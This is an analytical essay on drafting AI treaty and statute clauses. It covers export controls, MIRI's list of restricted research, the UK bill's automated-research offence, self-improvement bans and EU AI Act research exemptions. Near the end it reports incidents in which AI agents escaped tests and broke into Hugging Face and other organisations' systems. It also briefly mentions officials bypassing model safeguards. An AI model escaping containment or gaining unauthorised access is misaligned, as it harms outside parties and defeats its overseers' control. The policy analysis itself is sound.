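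The export rules on cryptography named a technology but used a much vaguer standard to decide what people could do with it. The United States had treated encryption as a munition since the 1950s, so exporting it required a licence. In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. It turned a hash function, a tool that can reveal whether someone has altered a file, into a cipher. The rules did not restrict hash functions, so Snuffle showed how easily a permitted program could become a restricted one. The State Department told Bernstein in 1993 that he needed a licence, and for nearly two years its decision appeared to cover his academic paper as well as the code.

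Bernstein sued, and in 1996 a federal district court held that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. Later that year it ruled that the licensing system was unconstitutional. The government moved most civilian encryption to the Commerce Department, under similar rules, and lost again. In May 1999 two of three appeals judges agreed with Bernstein. They objected that the rules let officials refuse a licence whenever they thought an export was inconsistent with national security and foreign policy interests, and provided no more specific standard, no firm deadline and no proper court review.

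This case did not settle whether the American government can restrict code, though people sometimes cite it as proof that the government cannot. The appeals court withdrew the 1999 opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before the rehearing took place, and a judge dismissed what remained of the lawsuit in 2003. Another appeals court also held in 2000 that source code is protected speech, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, but it sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were lawful. The 1999 opinion is still a good guide for drafters, because drafters can correct each fault that the judges found.

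### Export controls on two AI models

In June 2026, the American government used export controls on AI models themselves. Anthropic had just released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most capable models. On 12 June, the government ordered the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees (Chen 2026, *Anthropic is complying with a government order*). Officials had reportedly found ways to bypass the models' safeguards (Chow 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*).

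Anthropic disputed the government's reasoning but obeyed. It took both models offline (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026), so an order about foreigners cut off Americans too, presumably because the company had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones. The government later lifted the controls, and access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, 2026).

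Supporters of security powers can point out that officials had the models offline within days of seeing a problem, without first proving that either was a superintelligence. But the power they used sorts people by nationality, which has little to do with whether someone will misuse a model. It also affected allies. Four days after the order, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, cited it as a reason to worry about Britain's dependence on foreign technology, as Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records. A treaty that left such decisions to each member's view of its own security would probably draw many similar complaints.

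### Narrowing the clause

A drafter who wants to keep security language could begin by naming the harm. The British definition might then cover something like this:

> an AI system that, acting without human direction, would be likely to stop a party's government or armed forces from performing their essential functions across the country

This wording does not cover the cipher-breaking program, because an enemy would have to steal the messages, read them and act on them. It does not cover the rescue drone either. It would cover a system that could take control of the army's communications and keep officials out. The wording also sets a stricter causal standard than the kill switch amendment, because the system must be able to do the damage itself, not merely contribute to it.

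If "likely" means more likely than not, a laboratory could legally build a system with a 20 per cent chance of disabling the government, which nobody who wants a ban would accept. English law has a better definition. In a 1995 child protection case, the House of Lords held that harm is "likely" if there is a real possibility that one cannot sensibly ignore, given how grave the harm would be. Under that definition, a fairly small chance of losing control of the state would be enough, but a remote chance of a brief radar failure would not. The treaty would have to state this definition, because courts elsewhere may use another. Experts would still disagree about difficult cases, because nobody can calculate the probability for a kind of system that has never existed.

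Someone other than the accusing government should therefore review the decision. The kill switch amendment would require the minister to report a shutdown to Parliament within seven days and to seek a debate. It would also require regulations to give companies a route to the High Court, but only when officials used separate enforcement powers, such as closing premises. A company that objected to the shutdown order itself would have to rely on ordinary judicial review. When evidence is secret, British immigration courts already use special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who see the material and challenge it on behalf of a person who is not allowed to see it. A treaty body could similarly appoint reviewers from states not involved in the dispute.

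There is a good case for leaving officials some room for judgement. A list of harms reflects what its drafters could imagine, and the people who wrote the WTO's security clause in 1947 were thinking of the Second World War. An official who learns that a model has started behaving in an alarming new way cannot wait for governments to amend a treaty. Precise wording would also make it easier to design a dangerous system that falls just outside it.

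The UK bill's emergency directions are a more suitable place for that judgement than its definition of superintelligence. They would let a minister halt work when a precursor skill posed a "material risk" to British security, even if nobody had broken the law. The minister would have to give reasons, weigh how severe and imminent the risk was, and consider whether a less restrictive measure would be adequate. A direction could last six months, and the minister could renew it only after a review and a statement to Parliament. If the cryptanalysts received a direction by mistake, they would lose months of work, but that is much better than a prosecution. The main weakness is that the draft does not limit the number of renewals.

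In a treaty, this discretion should probably work in one direction only. Each member could stop more AI work than the treaty required if it believed its security was at stake, but could not cite security to permit work that the treaty banned. Large states may refuse to sign without some way out. The ABM Treaty let a party withdraw if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its "supreme interests", but required six months' notice and a statement of what those events were. The United States used this clause, which was also self-judging, to leave in 2002, but it had to do so openly and Russia had time to prepare.

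## Listing the forbidden lines of research

A computing limit does not stop a small team from finding a way to train a model with less computing, and a rule about abilities or security would apply to that team only after it had succeeded. To stop such work earlier, MIRI's drafters listed restricted research in Article VIII of their agreement. A list gives scientists more guidance than a word like "security" does, but this one has to describe discoveries that nobody has made yet.

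### From the first text to the revised one

Scher presented the treaty as work in progress at a seminar in August 2025 (*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*). The book that accompanies the first text came out in September. The introduction to *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (If Anyone Builds It) calls the text illustrative and admits that its drafters are "not well-versed in international law". MIRI's research paper followed in November, and the revised text came later.

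The original list, in If Anyone Builds It's *Article VIII*, has five items, and each would cover some ordinary work.

| The first text restricts | Ordinary work it would cover | Effect of the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Better or more efficient methods for frontier models | Model compression, optimisation theory | Frees most of it, if the gain is small |
| Decentralised training, and training on consumer hardware | Federated learning across hospitals | Leaves it in doubt |
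| AI paradigms beyond machine learning | Symbolic reasoning, computational neuroscience | Frees both for now |
| Better fabrication of AI-relevant chips and components | Research on transistors and memory | Leaves it in doubt |
| More powerful or more efficient AI chips | Low-power chips for medical devices | Probably frees them |

A division of the treaty's agency would sort the listed research into controlled and banned categories. Because the article does not include this sorting, a scientist whose work is on the list cannot tell from the treaty whether that work would require paperwork or lead to prosecution.

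The first version of the paper kept this broad approach. Scher and colleagues explained that the ban had to cover "all research that might make AIs more efficient to train" and anything that might make them more capable. They chose the phrase "development, deployment, or use" because today's division of the work into pre-training, later training and inference may not last, and AlphaGo, the leading Go program of 2016, already doesn't fit that division well.

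The revised text adds qualifiers such as "materially", "significantly" and "toward superintelligent performance", and removes other paradigms from the list. It also softens some of the enforcement. The paper's first version would have let inspectors monitor the whereabouts of people who had worked on restricted topics or were working near them, while the revised version mentions only their employment.

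### Compression and optimisation theory

Engineers compress a model by storing its weights less precisely, or by training a small model to imitate a large one. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 at 4 bits, which may let a clinic run it on a single machine. AI companies use the same techniques on their largest models, so a researcher who improves them for the clinic also makes frontier AI more efficient. The first text sets no minimum gain, so an improvement of 1 per cent would count.

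Optimisation theory is further from any product. Mathematicians in this field study how quickly a step-by-step procedure approaches the best answer, whether it is used to schedule power stations or to adjust a model's weights. A theorem about the right step size could reduce the computation needed for both.

The revision probably exempts most of this work, because few theorems or compression tricks make a material difference to the most advanced models. It would still cover a general method that halved the cost of training, as the drafters intend.

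### Research that would undermine inspections

In federated learning, several hospitals train one model without sharing patients' records. Each hospital trains a copy on its own scans and sends the resulting weights to a central computer, which averages them:

*w* = (*n*₁*w*₁ + *n*₂*w*₂ + … ) ÷ (*n*₁ + *n*₂ + … )

Here *w*₁ stands for the weights from the first hospital and *n*₁ for the number of scans it used, so a hospital with more scans has more influence. The central computer returns the average to every hospital, and the process repeats.

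A company that wanted to hide a large training run could use much the same procedure. Suppose a model has a billion weights of two bytes each, so one copy takes up 2 gigabytes. If the sites exchange copies after each of 100,000 training steps, each site has to send 200 terabytes. If they exchange copies only every 500 steps, each sends 400 gigabytes, which a 100-megabit internet connection can carry in about nine hours.

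This is why MIRI's draft restricts some research that would not make AI any more capable. With the methods of 2025, training needs far more communication between chips than inference does, and one of the draft's proposed checks depends on this difference. Inspectors could connect the chips in a declared data centre with slow cables, so that the owner could run existing models but not train new ones.

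The phrase "toward superintelligent performance" does not help the hospitals, because the objection to their method is not about performance. "Materially" and "significantly" help only if the hospitals' research would make little difference to inspectors. Hospitals that use an existing method unchanged are arguably not doing research, but a team that finds a way to exchange weights less often has made a discovery the drafters want to prevent.

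A narrower description would work better than an adjective. Much research on federated learning is about stopping patients' details from leaking through the weights, or coping with hospitals that use different scanners. Neither reduces the communication that training requires. A treaty could restrict only research into reducing that communication, which would leave most of the medical work legal.

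Consumer hardware is on the list for a related reason. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also predicts that better algorithms will probably eventually let people develop superintelligence on widely accessible hardware. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and think trying would be morally undesirable. But a ban on training methods "optimized for" such hardware would cover a student who adapts a small language model on a gaming computer, or a company whose phone keyboard adapts to its owner's vocabulary. Scher and colleagues' notes suggest a better condition, which is to restrict such research if it would pose a risk to verification.

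The first text also does not cover some research that would undermine inspections more directly, such as methods for disguising a training run as other work or for disabling the monitoring devices that inspectors attach to chips. The article's opening words refer to research that undermines the treaty, but only work that meets one of the five descriptions counts as restricted.

### Other kinds of AI

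The first text's broadest item is "paradigms beyond machine learning". Symbolic reasoning programs follow explicit rules of logic, and engineers use them to look for faults in railway signalling software. Under the first text, developing a new kind of logic program to arrange school timetables would be restricted research, however limited the program was. Computational neuroscientists simulate networks of brain cells, for instance to study how an epileptic seizure spreads. They are not usually trying to build AI, but some people hope to build it by copying the brain, so a university lawyer could not be sure the simulations were exempt.

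The revised text restricts neither group for now. Scher and colleagues say the restrictions might later expand to other paradigms that seem likely to lead to superintelligence.

The change gave up some protection, and the drafters admit that the agreement would not hold if a paradigm that needed little computing succeeded. A few people with ordinary computers might be able to develop one, and inspectors would probably not notice them. I still think the revision is right on this point, if only because the broader ban would have burdened thousands of harmless researchers and caught hardly any dangerous ones.

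### Chips

Chip research is on the list mainly because it could make inspections less effective. A simpler manufacturing process could allow AI chips to be made without monitoring. More efficient chips use less electricity for the same work, so they would make a secret data centre harder to find.

Hearing aids and heart monitors also need efficient chips, because they run small neural networks on a battery. The revision would probably allow work on these chips if officials measure "significantly" by comparison with data-centre chips. It gives less protection to a physicist studying a new transistor material, since a good material would improve every kind of chip, including those in data centres.

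In their notes on chip production, Scher and colleagues observe that today's AI chips are easy to recognise by their large high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. Article VIII could restrict only designs that exceed a stated amount of both. Designers choose those amounts at the start of a project, so they would know before doing the work whether the treaty applied.

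### Judging an improvement before it exists

Researchers who study training methods have no such specification to consult. The word "materially" refers to a discovery's effect, which they can learn, if at all, only by running the experiment.

Even a finished experiment may mislead them. Scher cites research by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the benefit of several of the most important innovations depends on the scale of training. Suppose a new method saves nothing at 10¹⁸ FLOP, but its efficiency relative to the old method grows by a quarter with each tenfold increase in computing. At 10²⁴ FLOP it is 1.25⁶ ≈ 3.8 times as efficient. A student who tested it only at the smaller scale would honestly report that it did not work.

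"Toward superintelligent performance" is harder still to apply, because nobody knows which research would lead to superintelligence. An official could count every improvement to a general-purpose model as a step in that direction, or count none until somebody gets close.

Drafters could replace "materially" with a number, so that a method counts if it reduces the computing needed for a given result by more than 10 per cent. That would be clearer, but it would allow small savings that add up to a large one. Eleven methods that each saved 10 per cent would all be legal and, if they worked together, would reduce the computing needed to 0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.31 of the original, a saving of more than two-thirds.

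Another approach, which Scher considers, is to require researchers in high-risk fields to register their projects in advance so that officials can judge the plans. Registration would mainly prevent accidental violations, but it would also make deliberate ones easier to recognise, because a researcher who avoided it would have broken a clear rule. If officials wrongly approved a project, they would be responsible for the mistake. But officials, like researchers, would have to guess what a project might lead to, and Scher concedes that the effects of research are inherently difficult to predict.

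Article IX would require each state to set up a secure system for reporting and containing "inadvertent discoveries", but it does not promise that people who report them will not be punished. It should promise this, because a researcher who fears prison has a strong reason to delete the results and tell nobody.

### Funding, teaching and publishing

The first text also forbids states to "assist, encourage, or share" banned research, for example by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it. These prohibitions don't apply to controlled research, so a professor could still lecture on a monitored project.

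Scher and colleagues wrote the list of activities with international projects in mind. Without it, if a company in one country hired an engineer in a second to operate chips in a third, each government could say that the forbidden research was happening somewhere else. They also suggest that governments start with publication and funding, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. Scher informally estimates that criminal penalties would reduce effort on frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

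The word "teaching" causes the most trouble. Most of the list refers to improvements and new designs, but one item names "distributed or decentralized training methods" without limiting it to new ones, and such methods are already in textbooks. If officials classed that item as banned, a lecturer who explained federated learning to medical students could be teaching banned research. The treaty could prevent this by saying that anything lawfully published before it was signed remained free to teach, print and discuss. Scher proposes a similar distinction for training runs, in which inspectors would check that every method was either previously known or irrelevant to frontier AI.

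New work is harder to review because computer scientists often develop their code in public, so a reviewer who saw only the finished paper would be too late. Scher accepts that this practice would have to change in high-risk fields, and suggests that researchers submit their results to the treaty's inspectors before publication, perhaps with software to speed up the review.

The American Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government order an inventor not to disclose or use an invention described in a patent application, and officials have issued hundreds of such orders on cryptography. The inventor receives an order about a particular document, whereas a ban on publishing a whole category leaves authors to decide for themselves whether their work belongs to it.

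### Suggestions for a better list

The MIRI team has not settled what Article VIII should contain, and one of the drafters admitted in an online discussion of the paper that they did not have good answers about the article's details. Scher's June 2026 paper on verification deliberately leaves open which research to restrict, although that choice affects how well inspectors can do their job. If a treaty banned all new training, software could look for signs of training in how chips were running. A realistic ban would allow some training, so the software would have to distinguish forbidden experiments from permitted ones.

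In the same discussion, a reader offered several tests, describing them as bad ideas that might prompt better ones. One would require researchers to name a specific task, such as predicting how proteins interact, and would rule out "predicting text" as too broad. This test is easy to apply in advance, but the inventors of the transformer could have passed it by naming translation, the main task on which they tested it.

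Another suggestion was to ban a system if other researchers could copy it into a different field and it worked well there. That would have caught the transformer, but it would also catch linear regression, which economists, doctors and engineers have used for generations.

The same reader proposed that developers run experiments to show that their system depends on knowledge of its field. A team could train a weather model with and without the equations for how air moves, and compare the forecasts. If the model was useless without the equations, its methods would probably not help anyone build a general-purpose AI. This seems the most promising of the tests, though a program like GraphCast, which learns mostly from past weather records, might fail it. Developers would also have to build a system before they could test it.

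Scher's paper makes one specific proposal. To prevent anyone from creating AI systems that could carry out forbidden research, a treaty might limit computer code to 5 per cent of a model's training data and require low scores on tests of AI research. Inspectors could measure both. But the hospital team that trained a model to find flaws in its own software would far exceed the 5 per cent limit if inspectors counted only the data used in the new training.

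Better data can also make models more capable, and Scher expects improvements in data to be hard to define. One option is to limit the use of AI-generated data. Medical researchers sometimes generate artificial scans of rare tumours because they have too few real ones, so they would need an exception.

### The British offence of automating AI research

ControlAI's draft of the UK bill restricts AI research only when AI systems carry it out "to a substantial extent" while acting with "material autonomy". Its examples cover nearly everything an AI researcher does, including choosing hypotheses, designing and testing systems, generating training data, changing how a system receives rewards, and designing specialised hardware. The penalties are the same as for developing superintelligence.

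A system has material autonomy if it determines or materially influences the objectives, agenda, designs or methods of the research, and no person has specified or approved these "in advance of each material stage".

Automatic hyperparameter search is a good test of this wording. Before training a model, researchers choose settings called hyperparameters, such as how far to adjust the weights at each step. Many let a program choose them. The simplest kind tries every combination on a fixed list. It does not adapt, so it is not an "AI system" under the bill. A more sophisticated program uses the results so far to pick the next settings. It is probably an AI system, and it influences the method. But a person normally specifies the range of settings and the measure of success before the search starts, so I expect a court to find no material autonomy. The answer is less certain for a program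 that searches for a new model design, because the person may have specified only the building blocks.

An AI coding agent is much more likely to meet the test. Suppose a doctoral student has a program that identifies birds from their songs, and asks an agent to make it more accurate overnight. By morning the agent has read the results, rewritten the training code and run 30 experiments, using methods it chose itself and nobody approved in advance. The student could comply by approving a list of 30 experiments before going to bed, but then the agent could not follow up an unexpected result without waking the student for approval.

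The student has two possible defences. The draft defines automated AI research as the *objective* of enabling AI systems to do such work, so a court might decide that the offence covers building automated researchers but not using them. The draft also says that the objective, if achieved, must be reasonably expected to make superintelligence significantly more likely or more feasible, and a better bird-song program would not. A prosecutor could answer that the bill orders the minister to list automated AI research, so Parliament has already decided that it meets this test. The drafters should settle both points, because work like the student's is now common.

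A large company might satisfy the test fairly easily. Suppose it runs 1,000 agents, each reaching a new stage once an hour. In an eight-hour day they produce 8,000 plans. If 40 employees share the approvals, each has to approve 200 plans, with 2.4 minutes for each. The draft does not require the employees to understand what they approve. Its rule on precursor skills disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but its test for material autonomy does not include that wording.

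The drafters could add those words here and limit the offence to research on models above a certain size. The bird-song project would then be legal, and the company would need reviewers with enough time and knowledge to refuse a plan. A size limit would miss agents that looked for better methods in small experiments, so the drafters would also have to count the computing that the agents themselves used.

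Scher noted in June 2026 that leading companies were already working to automate their own engineers and researchers, and thought AI systems might do most or even all AI research by the time a treaty entered into force. In that case, the offence would cover nearly the whole field unless people deliberately stayed involved.

### Banning only recursive self-improvement

Some politicians would restrict only recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same. In June, Isidore (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns that AI could soon escape human control* that the company thought AI might soon be able to develop itself without human involvement, and wanted the industry to build a "brake pedal".

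In September, Representative Ro Khanna announced plans for a Human Control Over AI Act. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the act would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency had approved the activity. *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (Common Dreams, 2026) also describes the ban as temporary.

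A ban like this would exempt most of the researchers whom MIRI's first text would cover. Chip designers, neuroscientists and people working on compression could continue their work as long as they did not hand it over to an AI system. Human researchers could also keep making training more efficient, so the ban could not replace Article VIII for anyone who wants to stop algorithmic progress altogether.

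The words "improve themselves" still need a definition. Read literally, they would cover a chess program that a student trains by having it play against copies of itself, which is a long-established method. But a company could say that its model had not improved *itself* if the model wrote the code for a successor with different weights and an employee started the training. A drafter should describe the activity as using one AI system to develop a more capable general-purpose one, and state how much human direction would take it outside the ban.

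In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2026) doubts that AI systems would choose to improve themselves, and warns that a narrow focus on this danger could block useful research, including work that might make AI safer, and distract people from more likely dangers. This doubt is only a weak objection to these bills, because companies can direct their systems to do AI research whatever the systems would otherwise choose. The warning about distraction is more persuasive, since people could also build a dangerous system using ordinary methods and more chips.

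California legislators proposed a package of AI bills on 7 December 2026 that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). One of the bills, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would instead limit the share of computing power that the largest developers could spend on recursive self-improvement, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). Developers would also have to wait before using a new model internally to train others, and a state office would adjust both limits every quarter. A draft federal law could override some of these rules, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

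Senator Josh Becker, who introduced that bill, said it would apply to the five laboratories moving fastest, so no university would have to worry about the definition. The five companies would still have to decide which of their computing counted as self-improvement, and would have an obvious reason to label it as something else. A limit set as a share of computing also allows more self-improvement work as a company grows. If the limit were 10 per cent, a developer with a million chips could use 100,000 of them for self-improvement, and 200,000 after doubling its number of chips.

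To set such a limit sensibly, governments need to know how much of this work is going on. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a bill described by the Office of Rep. Whitesides, would have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation track it. Federal evaluators could ask developers how much work their AI systems complete without human review, and how they estimated it. Treaty drafters could use the same figure to define "to a substantial extent" numerically, although companies would first have to agree on how to count work overseen by an employee who approves a plan every 2.4 minutes.

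## Exempting medicine, applied work and basic science

Drafters can add exemptions to a ban instead of narrowing it. They can exempt work by purpose (such as treating patients), field (such as medical imaging) or setting (such as a university laboratory). Work that qualifies under one of these exemptions may not qualify under another. A company that trains a general-purpose model to advise doctors has a medical purpose but does not work in a specialised field. A mathematics department looking for faster ways to train language models could qualify only by its setting.

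### The purpose test in the weapons conventions

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention bans biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other ...". The treaty has no list of forbidden germs. A vaccine maker can easily justify a flask of anthrax, but not a tonne of it, dried and milled to lodge in people's lungs. Type and quantity are evidence of purpose, so an accuser does not have to rely entirely on guesses about intentions.

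The Chemical Weapons Convention treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless it is intended for "purposes not prohibited" and its type and quantity are consistent with those purposes. These include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement.

The convention also has three schedules, which set out what members must declare and what inspectors check. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with few peaceful uses, such as sarin, and a country may hold no more than a tonne of them in total. Schedule 2 includes a chemical used to make both mustard gas and ballpoint ink. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, which killed more soldiers in the First World War than any other gas and is now a raw material for plastics. A factory may make thousands of tonnes of it, but the government has to declare the site.

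Even Schedule 1 allows some medical use. It lists nitrogen mustard, which doctors have used against lymphoma since the 1940s, but a laboratory can make less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for medical research without declaring them.

The purpose test has lasted partly because it covers unlisted poisons. The Novichok nerve agent used in Salisbury in 2018 was not on any schedule, but it was already a chemical weapon under the general definition. Members added the Novichok group to Schedule 1 the following year. They have also corrected schedules that got in the way of ordinary work. Laboratories that test shellfish need tiny amounts of saxitoxin, a Schedule 1 poison, and used to wait 30 days for each shipment from abroad. In 1999 members removed the wait for medical and diagnostic shipments of up to 5 milligrams.

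The test can still be abused. The Soviet Union hid much of its germ weapons programme inside Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made vaccines and medicines.

### When the feared product is also for sale

The chemical industry could accept a purpose test because it had no wish to sell nerve agents. But AI companies want to sell the most capable general-purpose systems they can build, and selling software is a peaceful purpose. A treaty that banned only AI with no peaceful purpose would therefore ban almost nothing they plan to do.

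A purpose test guards against people who intend harm, which is the danger the weapons conventions address. Scher and colleagues are mainly worried about an AI system that its developers cannot control, and a developer's sincere wish to cure cancer does not reduce that risk.

Software can also change its purpose quickly. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company, described an experiment with a program that proposed new drugs. The program normally penalised molecules that looked toxic, and the team made it reward toxicity instead. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX and new compounds that it predicted would be more poisonous. The researchers did not make any of them. A chemist with bad intentions would still have had to buy ingredients, but changing the program's purpose produced no physical material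 that an inspector could measure.

*Double-edged tech*, a briefing from the European think tank CFG, describes a similar problem with export controls, which rely on identifying specific uses of a technology. This is difficult when nobody can test everything a general-purpose model can do. The European Union's rules and the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among 42 countries, also exempt software that is "generally available to the public". If a treaty copied that exemption, a developer might escape the treaty's rules by publishing a model's weights.

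The part of the chemical test about types and quantities is more useful. An AI treaty could require a model's training data, outputs and size to be consistent with its stated purpose. The Evo 2 team could show inspectors that its large genome model was trained on DNA. A company that trained a supposed crop-disease model on novels and computer code would have to explain why. This requirement would not help a hospital that wanted to build a medical chatbot, because the chatbot would have to learn ordinary language and so would look much like any other general-purpose model.

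### The application exemption in the MIRI draft agreement

The revised text of Article VIII exempts work by field. It permits and encourages application-specific research that "does not advance general cognitive capabilities", such as medical diagnostics, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robotics for specific tasks. The exemption applies only to the limits on research, so a large scientific model could still exceed the separate computing limit.

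A research team knows whether it is working on a specific application, but it often can't know whether its method will advance general capabilities. For example, residual connections, now a standard part of language models, were first developed for recognising objects in photographs.

In 2015 Kaiming He and three colleagues at Microsoft Research were trying to train image-recognition networks with more layers. Extra layers should have helped, but a 56-layer network made more mistakes than a 20-layer one, even on the pictures it had trained on. The researchers changed each block of layers so that it calculated a correction and added it to its input:

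output = *x* + *F*(*x*)

Here *x* is what the block receives and *F*(*x*) is the correction. If no correction would help, the block can learn to make *F*(*x*) close to zero and pass *x* on almost unchanged. This design let the team train a network with 152 layers, which won that year's best-known image-recognition competition. About eighteen months later, the inventors of the transformer put residual connections throughout their translation program, and large language models have used them ever since.

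Medical research has also contributed unexpectedly to general AI. In 2015, Olaf Ronneberger and two colleagues at the University of Freiburg designed a network called U-Net to outline cells in microscope images. Engineers later built general image generators around it, including Stable Diffusion.

Under MIRI's text, an official in 2015 would probably have exempted both projects. The draft does not specify whether an exemption depends on what researchers can reasonably expect or on the eventual effect of their work. Under the first reading, the official's decision would have been right, though it would also have allowed a major advance. Under the second, He's team would have lost its exemption when somebody else used the method. Only the first reading would be a fair basis for penalties. The treaty could separately forbid people to adapt an exempt method for general-purpose models, though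 inspectors would find that hard to enforce after the method was published.

The article also states the exemption twice, in different words. Its first paragraph exempts applied research that does not advance general capabilities "toward ASI levels". The second permits and encourages such research but omits that phrase. A medical method that slightly improved chatbots would therefore be unrestricted under the first paragraph but not covered by the permission in the second. The drafters should use the first paragraph's wording in both places.

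Neither version mentions verification. Hospitals that found a way to train a shared model with much less communication could say that their work was application-specific and made no AI system more capable. The literal wording of the exemption covers them, even though the method could help someone hide a training run from inspectors. The drafters could deny the exemption to research that undermines verification, but the hospitals would then need permission again.

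"Scientific discovery" is the broadest example of a specific application in the first paragraph. It covers a program that predicts crystal structures, but it could also cover an AI system that reads papers, forms hypotheses and runs experiments in any science, which is close to what the drafters want to prevent. The condition about general capabilities would probably exclude such a system from the exemption, but naming particular sciences would be safer.

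Scher and colleagues hope the limits will do negligible damage outside AI, but accept that the limits may have to be "somewhat broad within AI". Their exemption fits that hope fairly well, since it gives good protection to a radiologist who applies an existing method but much less to a computer scientist who invents a new one for radiologists.

### The defences that the UK bill excludes

ControlAI's published draft of the UK bill exempts no field or setting. It also expressly rules out three defences to the charge of intentionally working towards superintelligence: good intentions, a link to other research and compliance with a voluntary safety code.

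The best argument against allowing good intentions as a defence is that the largest AI companies already present their general-purpose models as a way to cure diseases and speed up science. The companies that worry the drafters most would be the first to use that defence. They could also set up a small medical project and describe everything else as support for it.

The researcher's aim still matters under the draft, because the prosecution has to show that the activities were "designed to" develop superintelligence or facilitate it, for instance by improving a precursor skill. The researcher's reason for wanting that result does not matter. Criminal law often makes this distinction between intent and motive, as when someone who takes medicine from a shop for a sick child is still treated as intending to steal it.

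He's team would probably have been safe under this test, because recognising photographs is not a precursor skill and the researchers were not trying to improve one. They might therefore fare better under the British draft than under MIRI's, even though only MIRI's exempts applied research. A company that trained an AI system to design and produce antibiotics without human direction would have more difficulty. The skills overlap with those needed to make biological weapons, which the draft lists, and wanting only antibiotics would not be a defence.

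The exclusion of these defences does not extend to the separate charge of recklessness. For that charge, the court asks whether a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would have gone ahead despite the risk. A reasonable person might accept a small risk for a new antibiotic but not for a better advertising tool, so the benefits of the work could count. This does not help much if the team has broken the required precautions, because a breach materially connected with the risk is normally enough to prove recklessness.

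Individuals have a further defence if they can show they did not intend to take part in such work, could not reasonably have known they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. This might protect a biologist who supplied data to somebody else's project. A university or hospital charged as an organisation could not use it.

A licence would protect medical work better than a defence at trial. British law makes it a crime to possess heroin without authority, but doctors can prescribe it and the Home Office can license laboratories to hold it. If the AI bill let officials approve particular medical projects in advance, researchers would know before they began that their work was legal, and a company could not invent a medical purpose after being charged.

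### Exempting research and testing in Europe

The EU AI Act has two research exemptions. The first covers AI systems and models that developers create and use for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". The second covers research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. The Act's introductory text states that the law should respect the freedom of science and not undermine research.

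TU Eindhoven's *Finding the balance between ethics and innovation in AI* reports that a researcher asked the European Parliament in February 2023 to leave all research out of the planned law. It also warns that "the line between research and development is not fixed", and that companies will want assurances from researchers before turning a model into a product.

Neither exemption covers everything that an academic laboratory does. The testing exemption covers a hospital's tests of a tumour-detection program on stored scans, but not trials in real-world conditions. If doctors use the program to treat patients during the study, research may also no longer be the program's sole purpose. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that computer scientists may become liable under the Act by publishing code and models alongside their papers, as they usually do,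 on sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face.

These limits may catch harmless academics, but a dispute in 2026 raised the possibility that the exemption protects the largest laboratories. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. In another test, an Anthropic model gained "unauthorised access" to three outside organisations. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the European Commission's AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

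Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), an unnamed Commission official accepted in reply that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but said that it could do so once a model had escaped and affected the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in Europe.

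The Commission has also taken the broader position that a developer's duties for a model run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement", as it told Soares (2026) in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*. This is easier to defend for a model that a company eventually sells than for one it never releases. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation and that applying it to unreleased models "raises complex interpretive questions".

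According to OpenAI's own report, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face incident. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may still cover such models. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, similarly argues that the law applies once a company deploys a system internally. The Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use in the EU. On this view, the Act could cover a model that European staff used every day to write code, but would not cover the same model in a test. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that the incident probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules because of the testing exemption.

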